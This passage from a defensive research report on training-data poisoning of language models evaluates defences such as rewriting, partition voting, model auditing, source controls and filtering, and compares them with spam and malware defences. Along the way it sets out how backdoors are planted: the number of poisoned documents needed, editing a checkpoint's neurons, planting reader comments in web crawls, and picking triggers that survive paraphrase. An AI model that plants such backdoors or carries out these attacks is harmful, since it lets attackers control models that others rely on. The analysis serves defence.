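Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, so developers can rewrite them more carefully. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) gave the rewriting model several harmless examples similar to each item, to show it safe wording. They tested this on five known backdoors in four models and compared it with other defences, including CROW, which changes the fine-tuning process to make backdoors harder to learn, and CleanGen, which looks for suspicious tokens while the finished model is answering.

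| Defence | Average attack success | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 4.7 minutes |
| Rewriting with harmless examples | 30.7% | 6.5 minutes |
| Rewriting without examples | 40.2% | 5.3 minutes |
| CROW | 68.6% | 9.2 minutes |
| CleanGen | 49.0% | 33.7 minutes |

The times come from one attack on one model and include training, rewriting and answering the test questions. With CleanGen, answering the questions took 29 minutes instead of 18 seconds, and there would be a similar slowdown every time someone used the model, whereas rewriting happens only once.

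Rewriting was the best of these defences on average, but the backdoors still worked in almost a third of tests. The attacks also predated the defence, and an attacker who expected rewriting could choose a trigger that a paraphrase is likely to keep, such as ordinary words that carry part of the meaning.

### Guaranteed protection by voting

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a defence that does not need to recognise poison at all. It limits how much influence any one training item can have:

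1. Software assigns each item to one of *k* parts, using a number calculated from the item's own content. Adding other items cannot move it to a different part.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each part.
3. All the models vote on each new input, and the answer with the most votes wins.

A poisoned item enters only one part, so it can affect only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The number of poisoned items that cannot change the result is therefore

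(winner's votes − runner-up's votes) / 2

rounded down. If the gap is an even number, the rule for breaking ties may reduce this by one.

Suppose 101 models vote on whether an email is spam, with 71 voting "legitimate" and 30 voting "spam" (invented figures). At worst, 20 poisoned items would change the vote to 51 against 50, and the email would still count as legitimate. A 21st could reverse the result. Altering an existing item counts as two changes, because the new version may go into a different part of the training data.

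The defence guarantees that a limited amount of poison cannot change the winning answer, though that answer may still be wrong. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, so it cannot weaken as attackers adapt.

Even a unanimous vote is safe against at most *k*/2 poisoned items, so a stronger guarantee requires more parts. But each model then has less to learn from and makes more mistakes. Levine and Feizi measured the trade-off on images of handwritten digits and on small photographs:

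| Training images | Parts | Accuracy | Changes tolerated for half of test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| 50,000 photographs | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 photographs | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| 50,000 photographs | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |

A model can learn to recognise digits from only a few dozen examples, but photographs are harder. Dividing the set of photographs into more parts weakened the guarantee and lowered the accuracy, because the models agreed less often. The best guarantee for photographs covered nine changes, or 0.018% of the data.

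Training many models does not have to take longer than training one. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) trained 16 smaller models, each on part of a dataset of 1.28 million images. Training all 16 took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for a single full-sized model. However, processing new images took about six to eight times as long as with the single model, because all 16 models had to process each image.

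Voting is harder with language models because they write one token at a time, and each token affects what comes next. The models must either vote on every token before continuing or vote on whole phrases, where slight differences in wording may split the vote.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) tested voting on a task with short answers, choosing the right software tool for a request. The researchers divided 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of the same small model on each part. In the median case, an attacker would need to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the voting system choose a different tool. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

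Running the 500 models one after another on a single processor increased the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Running them all at once would bring it back to 0.3 seconds but would need far more hardware. A version that fine-tuned only the last three layers of each model was about six times faster, but its accuracy fell to 54% and its median guarantee to 163 examples.

The guarantees for longer answers were much weaker. With 20 models, the best method guaranteed that about the first eight tokens would stay the same if one example was poisoned, and only about one token if nine were. These guarantees also cover only the fine-tuning data. All the models began as copies of one pretrained model, so poison in the pretraining data could affect every vote.

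To protect pretraining, a developer would have to divide the whole corpus. Splitting 15 trillion tokens into 500 parts would leave 30 billion for each model. At the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter that Souly and colleagues used, that is enough for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The developer would also have to run all 500 models for every answer. The guarantee would cover at most 250 poisoned documents, the number that was enough to plant a simple backdoor in a single model. Covering the 500,000 documents in Hu and colleagues' main experiment would take at least a million models, each trained on about 15 million tokens.

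Better voting schemes may not help much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a model needs at least *n* clean examples to learn a task, a dataset of *N* examples can tolerate only about *N*/*n* poisoned ones, whatever the defence. If this is true, voting already provides close to the best possible guarantee. For a model that needs a tenth of the web to work well, no defence could then guarantee protection against more than about ten poisoned documents.

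But a guarantee assumes the worst case, in which a single poisoned item can completely control a model, and real attacks are usually less efficient. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the fine-tuning data in another experiment, the attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against single models but never more than 5.7% against 20 models voting. Voting can therefore be useful well beyond what anyone can prove, especially for small classifiers that take little compute to run many times. The filters that choose training data might be good candidates.

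### Testing the finished model

Ordinary performance tests are of little use for finding a backdoor. The largest models that Hu and colleagues poisoned averaged 58.5% on standard tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. The poisoned models also never produced the attacker's command when given a set of ordinary requests.

Developers could also have missed this backdoor if they had tested only the pretrained model. It seldom worked right after pretraining, even when the prompt contained its trigger, because the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation. The first stage of fine-tuning taught the model that format, and the backdoor then began to work, although the fine-tuning data was clean.

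Petri, an automated auditing tool, looks for bad behaviour by having one language model question the suspect model and another judge the conversation. Draganov and colleagues used it on models with a planted preference for a politician, and the scores hardly differed from those of a clean model. Asking the models direct questions, such as what their favourite thing was, worked better. A judging model flagged 100% of these tests as suspicious, but it also flagged 30% of tests of a clean model.

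A false positive rate of 30% is manageable if the developer has a clean version of the model for comparison, but they are unlikely to have one when the poison is in the pretraining data. Direct questions were also much less effective when the fondness appeared only after a trigger.

Some researchers instead look for signs of a backdoor in the model's internal activity. Halloran and Bhatt describe early detectors that seemed able to recognise backdoored behaviour this way, but later research found that they were unreliable and that their success depended heavily on how much of the data was poisoned. Another approach, from research on image classifiers, searches for a small change to the input that would make the model give a particular answer, since such a change could be a trigger. This search is harder with a language model, which can produce any text, than with a classifier, which has a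 limited list of answers to check.

### Poisoned copies of ready-made models

Many developers download a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's internal numbers, and fine-tune it. If the checkpoint contains a backdoor, they inherit it, which is why Minnich and colleagues warned about poisoned checkpoints in November 2026. Scanning services check downloaded models for malicious programs, but *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out that they look only for code that runs when the file loads. They do not test how the model behaves afterwards.

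Someone who can alter a model checkpoint may not need to poison any training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that researchers gave a capable agent a backdoor by editing fewer than ten of its neurons, the small units that make up the model. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the technique required no retraining and that the agent ran the attacker's command when the trigger appeared.

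Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents could detect this kind of tampering, because the edited numbers looked abnormal. That helps people who download models, but it may not help much against poisoned training data. A backdoor learned in pretraining is probably spread over many more neurons, and it develops in the same way as everything else the model learns. Comparing a file's hash with the original publisher's would also expose an edited copy, but not a backdoor that the publisher had accidentally trained into the model.

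### Repair by further training

A developer who suspects poison can train the model further on clean data, which costs much less than retraining from scratch. This sometimes works, as against the planted brand preferences in Graf and colleagues' larger models. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) also describes successful repairs, but warns that further training does not protect against every attack and that some attackers design their poison to survive it.

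Hu and colleagues' strongest backdoor did not weaken as clean fine-tuning went on. It succeeded on 92.0% of requests after the first stage and about as often after the other two. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites a similar result from Anthropic, in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove a backdoor.

Repairs can also target the backdoor more directly. Fine-pruning deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, since a backdoor may depend on them, and then fine-tunes the rest of the model. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* reports that this can greatly weaken backdoors with little loss of accuracy. Other methods reset some of the model's internal numbers to zero or replace them with those from a clean model. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* warns that such methods can delete something useful. A developer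 whose whole corpus is suspect may also have no clean model to copy from.

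## Would controlling the sources of training data last longer than filtering its content?

Controlling sources would probably last longer than filtering content, provided that attackers find a lost source hard to replace. They can reword a text with almost no effort, but getting a trusted place to publish it requires spending money or time, or risking a break-in. But source controls quickly lost their effect in the past when sources were easy to replace. Spammers whose IP addresses were blocklisted hijacked more computers, whereas sellers who lost a bank account could need weeks to open another. Source controls also discard a lot of honest text, and they don't stop an attacker who is a trusted publisher.

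### Old defences and their counterparts

Four controls on spam and malware have close counterparts for training data, but none of the pairs matches exactly.

| Older control | Counterpart for training data | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sender authentication | Hashes and signatures on data | They don't identify the visitor who wrote a comment |
| IP reputation | A domain's age and record | Few people notice or report a poisoned page |
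| Blocking macros | Leaving out reader comments | On a forum, visitors' posts are the content |
| Checks on new accounts | Requiring an account to post | The website does the work and the AI developer benefits |

Email authentication tied each message to a domain, much as a web page's address already names its domain. But developers have no way to tell whether a page has changed since someone approved it, and no record of who wrote each part.

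### What a hash can prove

When a dataset is a list of web addresses, the curator can publish a hash of each file's content with its address. The developer's software computes the hash again after downloading the file, and discards the file if the two differ. The usual method, SHA-256, has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, so an attacker who buys a listed domain has no practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

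Hashes protect a dataset only if someone checks them. Two older collections of face photographs came with hashes, but only one of the six most popular download programs for each collection verified them. Some curators instead use perceptual hashes, which depend on how a picture looks and so tolerate resizing. Attackers can defeat these by adjusting a poisoned picture until its hash matches the original's.

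An attacker who can replace both a file and its published hash can also defeat the check. A digital signature prevents this, because only the holder of a secret key can sign the list of hashes, but anyone can verify the signature. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the NSA, CISA and other agencies in the US, UK, Australia and New Zealand, recommends signing the original data and having anyone who later changes it sign the change. It also recommends keeping a ledger of changes where people can add entries but not alter old ones.

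None of this shows that the original was free of poisoning. If a page already contained a planted claim when the curator computed its hash, the hash protects that claim too. NSA, CISA and partners similarly warn that content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits, do not show whether the file's content is true. They also point out that a web crawl has no earlier, approved version to compare with. A hash can show that nobody has altered the archive since the crawl, but most poisoning would happen before then.

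### Giving people time to remove poison

An attacker who wants a false statement in the official copy of Wikipedia has to add it just before the software copies the article, and copying articles in random order makes that moment hard to predict. Editors took about 2.5 hours on average to reverse vandalism on English Wikipedia, according to the researchers who discovered this attack. If the software copies an article at a random moment within 24 hours, an edit that lasts 2.5 hours has about a 10% chance (2.5/24) of being copied.

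Wikipedia could also delay releasing each copy while trusted editors make corrections. The same researchers estimated that extending the delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%, so a fifth as much would remain in the copy. NSA, CISA and partners recommend both random ordering and delayed release. Both measures work less well on neglected articles and in languages with few editors, and an attacker with many accounts could keep restoring a malicious edit.

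Graf and colleagues propose comparing successive crawls, which would work in a similar way for ordinary web pages. If a news article has three comments in one crawl and five in the next, the developer can flag the two new ones, or leave them out until they appear in a later crawl so that the site's moderators have time to delete spam.

But legitimate pages also change often, so a change is weak evidence of an attack. A patient attacker can post early and wait for the second crawl. The delay also achieves little on most websites, which lack editors like Wikipedia's. Many of the hacked sites in the GR botnet stayed infected for months.

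### Leaving out what visitors wrote

Comment-aware extraction uses the code around a comment section to separate it from the main article, so that a developer can drop the comments. Like Microsoft's block on macros, this closes a route regardless of what the attacker sends through it. Developers would lose little data, because only 3.4% of the pages that Graf and colleagues scanned had comments, and the articles themselves would stay.

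When criminals could no longer use macros, they moved to other kinds of file, and poisoners could likewise move from comments to forums and wikis. The comparison with macros fails at that point, because a developer who removed everything that visitors had written would have almost no training data left. An attacker could also put all 250 documents on a new website for the price of a domain and some hosting. So dropping comments is of limited use unless the developer also checks which websites it accepts.

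Websites could make it harder to plant comments by requiring accounts, limiting how often people can post, and flagging repetitive comments. Graf and colleagues note that a few platforms, such as WordPress, run a large share of comment sections, so changes to those platforms could protect many sites at once. Requiring accounts might have a limited effect, because only about 23% of comment pages let people post without one, and spammers have controlled more than a million Yahoo accounts.

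An email provider that checks new accounts protects its own users. A website that checks them may get less spam, but it gains nothing from protecting someone else's AI model, so it is unlikely to put much effort into stopping polite, relevant comments that promote one brand.

### Judging a website by its record

Source reputation is useful only if a website's other pages help predict what the next one will be like. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) tested this for quality by scoring about three million pages from 530,000 websites with ten classifiers that developers use. Roughly half of the variation in scores was between websites, and the rest between pages of the same site. A sample of three pages predicted the quality of a site's remaining pages moderately well (a rank correlation of 0.53, where 1 is perfect).

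These classifiers estimate how useful a page is for training, which is weak evidence that its publisher is honest. A poisoner could publish useful pages first and add poisoned ones later, much as search spammers used honey pots.

*CRED-1* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) scores a domain's credibility from 0 to 1 using its age, its popularity, its appearances in fact-checks and Google's records of dangerous sites. Email providers judge IP addresses in a similar way. However, CRED-1 is designed for warnings in web browsers, and it covers only 2,672 domains, all from existing lists of doubtful sites, so a new domain would have no score.

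*CrediBench* (2025) describes a model that scores unlisted domains using the links between sites in Common Crawl, the text of their pages and changes over time. It classified domains correctly 85% of the time, compared with 56% for earlier methods. That is a big improvement, but the error rate is still high for a blocklist. Suppose that 1% of websites deserve blocking (an invented figure) and that the model correctly classifies 85% of both good and bad sites. Out of 100,000 sites, it would flag 850 bad ones and 14,850 good ones.

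An attacker can also buy a domain that is already old. A developer could respond by resetting a site's record whenever registration data suggest a new owner. A search of image datasets for purchased domains used such data, but two of its matches were domains that had lapsed briefly without changing hands. Resets would therefore penalise some honest owners who had forgotten to renew.

NSA, CISA and partners call decisions about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient". For crawled data, they suggest relying on consensus, for example by accepting a picture's caption only if the same pair appears on many websites. Consensus works poorly for text, because much valuable writing appears in only one place. A network like Pravda, with its millions of articles, could also fake agreement between sites.

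### Admitting only chosen sources

A stricter policy is to train only on licensed or carefully curated collections. An outsider would then have to get text past a publisher's editors or into the developer's own systems. But the open web supplies nearly all the documents in public corpora. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl provides 97% of the documents available for Olmo 3's training corpus and all of those in FineWeb.

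Research on opt-outs gives some idea of how losing sources affects a model. Website owners can ask AI companies not to use their pages, usually through a file of instructions for crawlers. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compared models of 1.5 billion parameters trained with and without the sites that had opted out by January 2025. Leaving those sites out hardly reduced the models' general knowledge, but excluding major publishers made them worse at biomedical questions.

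That is encouraging for developers who want to drop a few risky sites, but it doesn't show that they could drop most of the web. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) found opt-outs on only 1.33% of the websites it could reach, and admitting only chosen sources would exclude far more sites.

*Apertus* (2025), which describes an open multilingual model, shows that developers can apply source controls to old data. The model's developers removed sites from past crawls if the owners had since opted out. The same method could remove sites later found to be compromised, though it would not repair models already trained on them.

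Restricting sources would most hurt small websites and less-used languages. Common Crawl uses links to choose sites. When Ostendorff simulated crawls that fetched a tenth of the pages, choosing the best-linked sites roughly halved the number of top-level domains (endings such as .pl or .org) compared with choosing at random. Graf and colleagues warn that languages with little text online may also be the easiest to poison, because an attacker needs less text to make up a large share of the data. Restricting sources would therefore remove honest pages from languages that have few of them and may most need protection.

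*Utility Under Attack* (2026), a study of poisoned memory in AI agents, points out that tests miss such losses if they count only blocked attacks. These tests would give a perfect score to a filter that rejected every page.

Licensing would also give large publishers more power. A national newspaper or a scientific publisher can negotiate with an AI company, but the owner of a small forum probably can't, and a small AI developer may be unable to pay for licences. The biomedical results suggest that publishers would have the most leverage in specialised fields, where developers have fewer other sources of data.

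### What developers use and what they disclose

Adoption of source controls is patchy. At least eight image datasets now come with hashes, and domain blocklists are routine. Ostendorff found that the published filtering methods otherwise rely almost entirely on a page's text. The main exception is that some corpora start from pages that social media users have linked to.

Official advice is much stricter than this practice. NSA, CISA and partners tell organisations to use only authoritative sources as far as possible, and to avoid web-crawled datasets they lack the resources to check. This guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI. For companies that build large models, the agencies acknowledge that filtering out malicious data is a "best-effort endeavor" and that nobody can yet prescribe precise methods.

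Outsiders can rarely tell what source controls a commercial developer uses. Anthropic's *model training notice*, for example, explains that its crawler collects pages that anyone can freely browse, but does not list the individual sites. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI, Google and Mistral published only brief descriptions of the training data for their new models, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*.

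New laws require developers to disclose somewhat more about their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) explains that California's AB 2013 requires them to post high-level summaries of their datasets. The EU's AI Act also requires a summary, which should list the top 10% of the domains a developer scraped, with a shorter list for small firms, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the EU's template for this summary requires less detail about licensed data, so outsiders may learn the least about licensed sources, which developers control most closely.

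Compliance has been poor so far. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that none of the developers had named the websites they crawled, and that most mentioned Common Crawl without specifying which crawl. The EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

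Fuller disclosure would let outsiders check whether a model was trained on data from a site known to be compromised. It could also help attackers choose targets, a point Graf and colleagues make about fully open models, whose developers publish both their sources and their filtering software.

### Hacked, bought and infiltrated sources

The main objection to source controls is that attackers can take over a trusted source. Search spammers hacked established websites and bought expired domains, and the Shai-Hulud worm spread through software publishers' accounts. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from an American intelligence research programme on backdoors, calls for ways to detect when supposedly authoritative sources have been hijacked.

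The usual reply is that source controls don't have to stop every attack if they make each placement expensive. Solving CAPTCHAs for the roughly 6,300 comments needed to plant 250 documents would have cost at most $126 at 2010 prices. To use invented figures for comparison, suppose developers accept only established websites, an old domain with a good record costs $200, and 20 of its pages reach the corpus before developers block it. The attacker would need 13 domains to plant the same 250 documents. They would cost $2,600, at least 20 times as much as the CAPTCHAs.

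That price would deter a fraudster who expects to make a few hundred dollars, but not a government. Larger attacks would be harder to pay for or hide. At the same prices, planting the 500,000 documents that Hu and colleagues used in their main experiment would take 25,000 domains and $5 million.

These results depend heavily on the limit of 20 pages per domain. If one hacked website could supply all 250 documents, the attacker would need only one break-in. Developers could cap how much they take from each site, much as Bursztein advised limiting how much one user can contribute to a spam filter. But a cap of 20 pages would discard almost all of Wikipedia. Limits on each author would do less damage, though they work only on sites that record who wrote what.

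Good records of where data came from make a takeover less valuable to the attacker, because a developer who finds one planted page can trace everything else from the same source. Few developers could do that today. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) attributes this gap to a lack of data governance that can show "which sources influenced which model behavior".

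Source labels can also fail when nobody has taken over the source. *Utility Under Attack* distinguishes between a source that has gained more trust than it deserves and a correct label on harmful text. State media fit the second case, because their text may mislead even when its label is correct. A government newspaper may have an old domain, many readers and complete control over its pages, so it could pass every check described here. To exclude it, a developer would have to judge its owner or what it publishes. Excluding all state media would remove 17.8% of the Uyghur pages.

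## Where does training-data poisoning differ from spam and malware?

Poisoners have to publish their material before AI developers decide how to filter it, which gives developers an advantage that email providers lack. Poisoners also wait much longer than spammers to find out whether an attack worked. However, developers see few signs of a backdoor, and a few hundred documents may be enough to plant a simple one. A filter as accurate as those that made spam almost harmless could therefore still let a determined poisoner succeed.

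### The order of moves

A spam filter is already running when a spammer writes a message, so the spammer can adapt to it. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this as a game in which the spammer loses points for each change to a message and gains points if it gets through. The spammer therefore makes the changes that fool the filter for the fewest points, unless those changes would lose more points than the message would gain. In one version, getting a message through gained 20 points and each added word lost 1, so the spammer could add up to 20 words.

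Dalvi and colleagues compared an ordinary Bayesian filter with one that accounted for the spammer's expected changes, using 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. For each message, the second filter identified which spam messages the spammer could have disguised to look exactly like it, and counted their probability as evidence of spam.

| Filter | Spammer | Spam missed | Legitimate mail blocked |
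|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Does not adapt | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary | Adds words | 481 (all) | 2 |
| Anticipating | Adds words | 93 | 0 |

Anticipation worked less well when the spammer replaced words with synonyms. The ordinary filter then missed 408 spam messages and the anticipating one 164.

These results rest on the generous assumptions that each side knew the other's costs and that the spammer did not expect the filter to anticipate its changes. When both sides kept adapting, the filter's performance swung between two levels and never settled. The spammer added words typical of legitimate mail until the filter began to count them as signs of spam, then switched to other words, and the original ones became useful again.

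Dalvi and colleagues also assumed that nobody had tampered with the filter's training data. Poisoning violates that assumption, but it also means that the attacker moves first instead of the defender. A poisoner cannot change the copy of a page or picture that a crawler has saved, while the developer can still choose how to filter it and train on it.

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) argued that this order gives developers a lasting advantage. The paper studied Fawkes and LowKey, public tools that let people poison training data to protect their privacy, by slightly altering their photographs before posting them online. A facial recognition system trained on the altered photographs should then fail to recognise the same people in unaltered ones.

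The tools worked against a standard system, which misidentified their users in 55% to 77% of test photographs, compared with 8% for other people. But the researchers could run the tools too, so they altered photographs of other people and trained the system to treat the original and altered versions alike. Its error rate for the tools' users then fell to the average for everyone. They also built a detector that caught 99.8% of altered photographs, and 99.8% of the photographs it flagged had been altered.

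Developers could even do nothing and wait. Fawkes came out in July 2020, and by March 2021 it could not fool a new recognition model, although nobody had designed the model to resist it. A stronger version of Fawkes came out that April, but it could not protect photographs that people had already posted. One system failed completely when all of a person's photographs carried the new alterations, but it made errors only 6% of the time when half carried the old ones.

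The argument is weaker for language models. A face changes slowly, so a company can ignore new photographs and rely on old ones, but a chatbot needs recent text. Fawkes and LowKey also exploited quirks of particular image models, which newer models may not share. A false claim about a brand is written in ordinary language, which a better model will probably understand at least as well. In one backdoor experiment on language models, the attack worked best on the largest model.

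### Nightshade and LightShed

Artists use the free tool Nightshade to make image generators learn the wrong thing from their pictures. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) explains that a few pictures could be enough because, although a generator may learn from hundreds of millions of pictures, only a small share of them show any one thing. In a dataset of 600 million captioned pictures, more than 92% of the nouns examined each appeared in fewer than 240,000 captions (0.04%).

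Shan and colleagues could control what Stable Diffusion XL, then a new image generator, drew for a chosen word with fewer than 100 specially altered pictures. In one attack, 50 pictures were likely to be enough to make it draw a cow whenever someone asked for a car. When they attacked 250 words at once, the generator could no longer produce meaningful pictures of anything.

Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) published *LightShed*, a defence against Nightshade, 22 months after the Nightshade paper. They used the public tools to alter their own pictures and trained a detector on them. It caught 99.98% of Nightshade pictures with no false alarms, and could also remove the alterations.

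Removing such alterations may no longer require a special tool. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave ordinary image-editing models simple instructions such as "Denoise the image". This defeated six kinds of protection and did better than LightShed in a user study of pictures protected by Mist, another tool for artists. The researchers then tried and failed to design alterations that would survive the editing.

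Updating the artists' tools has not helped much either. Nightshade's makers also produce Glaze, which is meant to stop generators from copying an artist's style. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) reports that Glaze 2.0 protected pictures no better than the previous version against a known method of removing its alterations, though the test used only one artist's work. The makers later released version 2.1 and claimed that it resisted such methods better, according to *GLEAN* (2024). An update cannot protect pictures already downloaded. *Glaze* (2023), the paper that introduced the tool, acknowledges that staying effective against future methods is an inherent problem.

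All this supports Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, but Nightshade was an unusually easy target. Its makers had to release it publicly so artists could use it, which let anyone who wanted to defeat it produce as many labelled examples as they needed. A criminal or a government that plants its own poison can keep the method secret, and developers would have no labelled examples to train a detector on.

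### A trained model is fixed too

LightShed can clean a dataset, but it cannot repair a generator that has already learned from poisoned pictures. Training the first version of Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 processor-hours and cost $600,000, according to Shan and colleagues. Because of such costs, developers often continue training an existing model instead of starting again. Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 all built on earlier versions, so poison in one version could have carried over to the next.

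Email providers face a much smaller version of this problem. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009) notes that collecting and labelling new examples is expensive for spam filters too. But once a provider has them, a Bayesian filter can learn from them by updating its word counts, while a language model's developer may have to repeat weeks of training on a thousand or more processors.

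The order of moves therefore favours developers before training and attackers afterwards. An attacker can study the finished model and use a backdoor until the developer discovers it. The developer might then block the trigger or try to repair the model, but cannot make people replace copies they have already downloaded.

### Feedback for attackers and warnings for defenders

A spammer can send a test message to their own Gmail account and see within minutes whether it reaches the inbox. Early attacks on filters were largely blind, according to the website 150sec, because messages disappeared without any reliable sign of which tricks had worked. By 2010, however, Cutwail's customers could test their messages on a copy of SpamAssassin before sending them.

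A poisoner can search Common Crawl's public archives to see whether a page was saved, but cannot see which pages a commercial developer kept. They may then wait months for a model trained on the new data. Frequent releases do not necessarily shorten the wait, because several versions of a model may share the same pretraining. Even after release, it can be hard to tell whether a model's slight preference for one brand came from the planted text or from what other people wrote.

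Poisoners can test their attacks on small models. Graf and colleagues trained their largest model in about nine hours on four servers. But the brand preferences they planted survived fine-tuning much better in the smallest models than in the largest, so a small-scale test could mislead an attacker about a commercial model. Poor feedback helps developers most against attackers who need several attempts, and less against those who can plant far more text than they expect to need.

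Developers also get poor feedback, because users have nothing to report until someone triggers a backdoor. Even then, the result may look like an ordinary model mistake. Poor feedback favours attackers, as it did in targeted malware attacks, which could go unnoticed for months.

Developers can partly make up for this by removing text that looks only slightly suspicious, because false positives harm them less than they harm an email provider.

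### How quickly each side responds

Which side moves first also depends on how quickly each one adapts. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar et al., 2021) describes a hypothetical provider that retrains its filter every couple of hours while spammers change their messages once a week. The spammers gain little by adapting to the current filter, because it will soon change. They have to choose messages that will work after the filter responds, so in effect they move first. If the filter stays the same for months, the spammers can adapt to it and the provider moves first.

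The table compares adaptation times in the three older contests with those in poisoning. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different kinds of response.

| Contest | Attackers | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Email spam | Minutes to reword a message to pass a public filter (estimate); years to replace sending software (estimate) | 3 hours to blocklist nearly half of new bots; about 18 hours for 90% |
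| Web spam | Under 24 hours to get pages into results for a popular search; 7–15 days on average to replace a seized shop | Over 48 hours for Google to start countering the pages; 48–68 days on average to seize a shop's domain |
| Malware | 11 days on average between repackings; weeks or months to copy a new method that works | No delay for a reputation system that warns about unknown files; 312 days on average before disclosure of a secretly exploited flaw |
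| Training-data poisoning | Minutes to rewrite text (estimate); months to learn whether it worked (estimate) | 8 months until a new model resisted Fawkes and 22 until LightShed; 56 days to retrain the larger Olmo 3 model, and probably longer for leading models (estimate); no limit if nobody notices the poison |

Attackers may respond slowly only because nobody is trying to stop them. Wang and colleagues found that the membership of the GR search-spam botnet changed little compared with that of email botnets, and suggested that defenders were doing little to disrupt it. Few developers are known to have tried to stop poisoners, so poisoners' current behavior is weak evidence of how fast they could adapt.

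In data poisoning, attackers and defenders both move slowly because both depend on when developers train new models. Before each training run, a developer can keep applying new filters to the same saved pages, and the attacker cannot respond until the next crawl. The extra filtering helps only if the developer has some idea what to look for.

### What a 99.9% filter would do

The harm from spam is roughly proportional to the amount that gets through. If each message wastes five seconds of someone's time, a filter that removes 99.9% of the messages also removes 99.9% of the wasted time. Much ordinary malware works similarly, since blocking more files means fewer infected computers.

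A backdoor differs in that its harm has a threshold, so what matters is whether the attacker can plant enough poisoned documents to reach it. In experiments with backdoors that made models output gibberish, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not, regardless of model size.

Without any new defence, an attacker would need to place about 6,300 reader comments to get 250 documents into a corpus. Suppose that developers add a filter that stops 99.9% of the planted comments that now survive. The number becomes

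comments placed: 250 / (0.719 × 0.055 × 0.001) ≈ 6.3 million

An attacker who still placed only 6,300 comments would get a quarter of a document into the corpus on average, and the backdoor would almost certainly fail. The threshold helps the developer here, because a poisoner who falls well short of it gets nothing, while a spammer who loses 99.9% of their messages may still make a few sales.

Cost alone might not stop the larger campaign. At the prices CAPTCHA-solving services charged in 2010, solving CAPTCHAs for 6.3 million comments would cost between $6,300 and $126,000, which a company or government could afford.

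Hiding the attack would be harder. If 3.4% of the 2.2 billion pages in Common Crawl's November 2026 crawl have comments, that is about 75 million pages. At the rate Graf and colleagues found, about 17 million of those would let people post without an account, and the attacker would have to comment on more than a third of them. WordPress runs 85% of the comment pages in the study's sample, so the companies that supply its spam protection would have a good chance of noticing.

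The filter would be even more effective against attacks that need more text. The backdoor that ran an attacker's command on the user's computer worked reliably with about 500,000 poisoned documents. Planting that many would take 12.6 million comments without the filter and 12.6 billion with it. There are far too few comment pages for that, so the attacker would need another way to plant the documents.

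An attacker who wants to make a model worse in general would also struggle, because the damage depends on the poisoned share of the corpus. In the simplest mathematical model of this damage, cutting that share to a thousandth of its size cuts the damage to a millionth.

However, the 6.3 million figure assumes that every comment has the same small chance of passing the filter. Real filters tend to miss particular kinds of text. One word-counting filter caught every poisoned example in one fine-tuning dataset and none in another. An attacker who finds a type of comment that the filter often misses can keep using it:

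| Share the filter stops after the attacker adapts (invented) | Comments needed |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 6.3 million |
| 99% | 630,000 |
| 90% | 63,000 |
| 50% | 12,600 |

If the filter still stopped half of the planted comments, the attacker would need only twice as many as without the filter. Rewriting comments did not help them pass today's filters, which score whole pages. A filter for planted comments would have to judge the comments themselves, so their wording would matter more. Keeping that filter private would make it harder for the attacker to find wording that gets through.

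An attacker could also avoid the filter by placing text where developers do not apply it. Developers usually take Wikipedia from its official copies, so a filter for web comments would not check a false statement there. If a developer exempts established websites, an attacker who takes over one of them may need to plant only about 250 pages that pass the other curation steps. Improving the comment filter from 99.9% to 99.99% would not affect that attacker.
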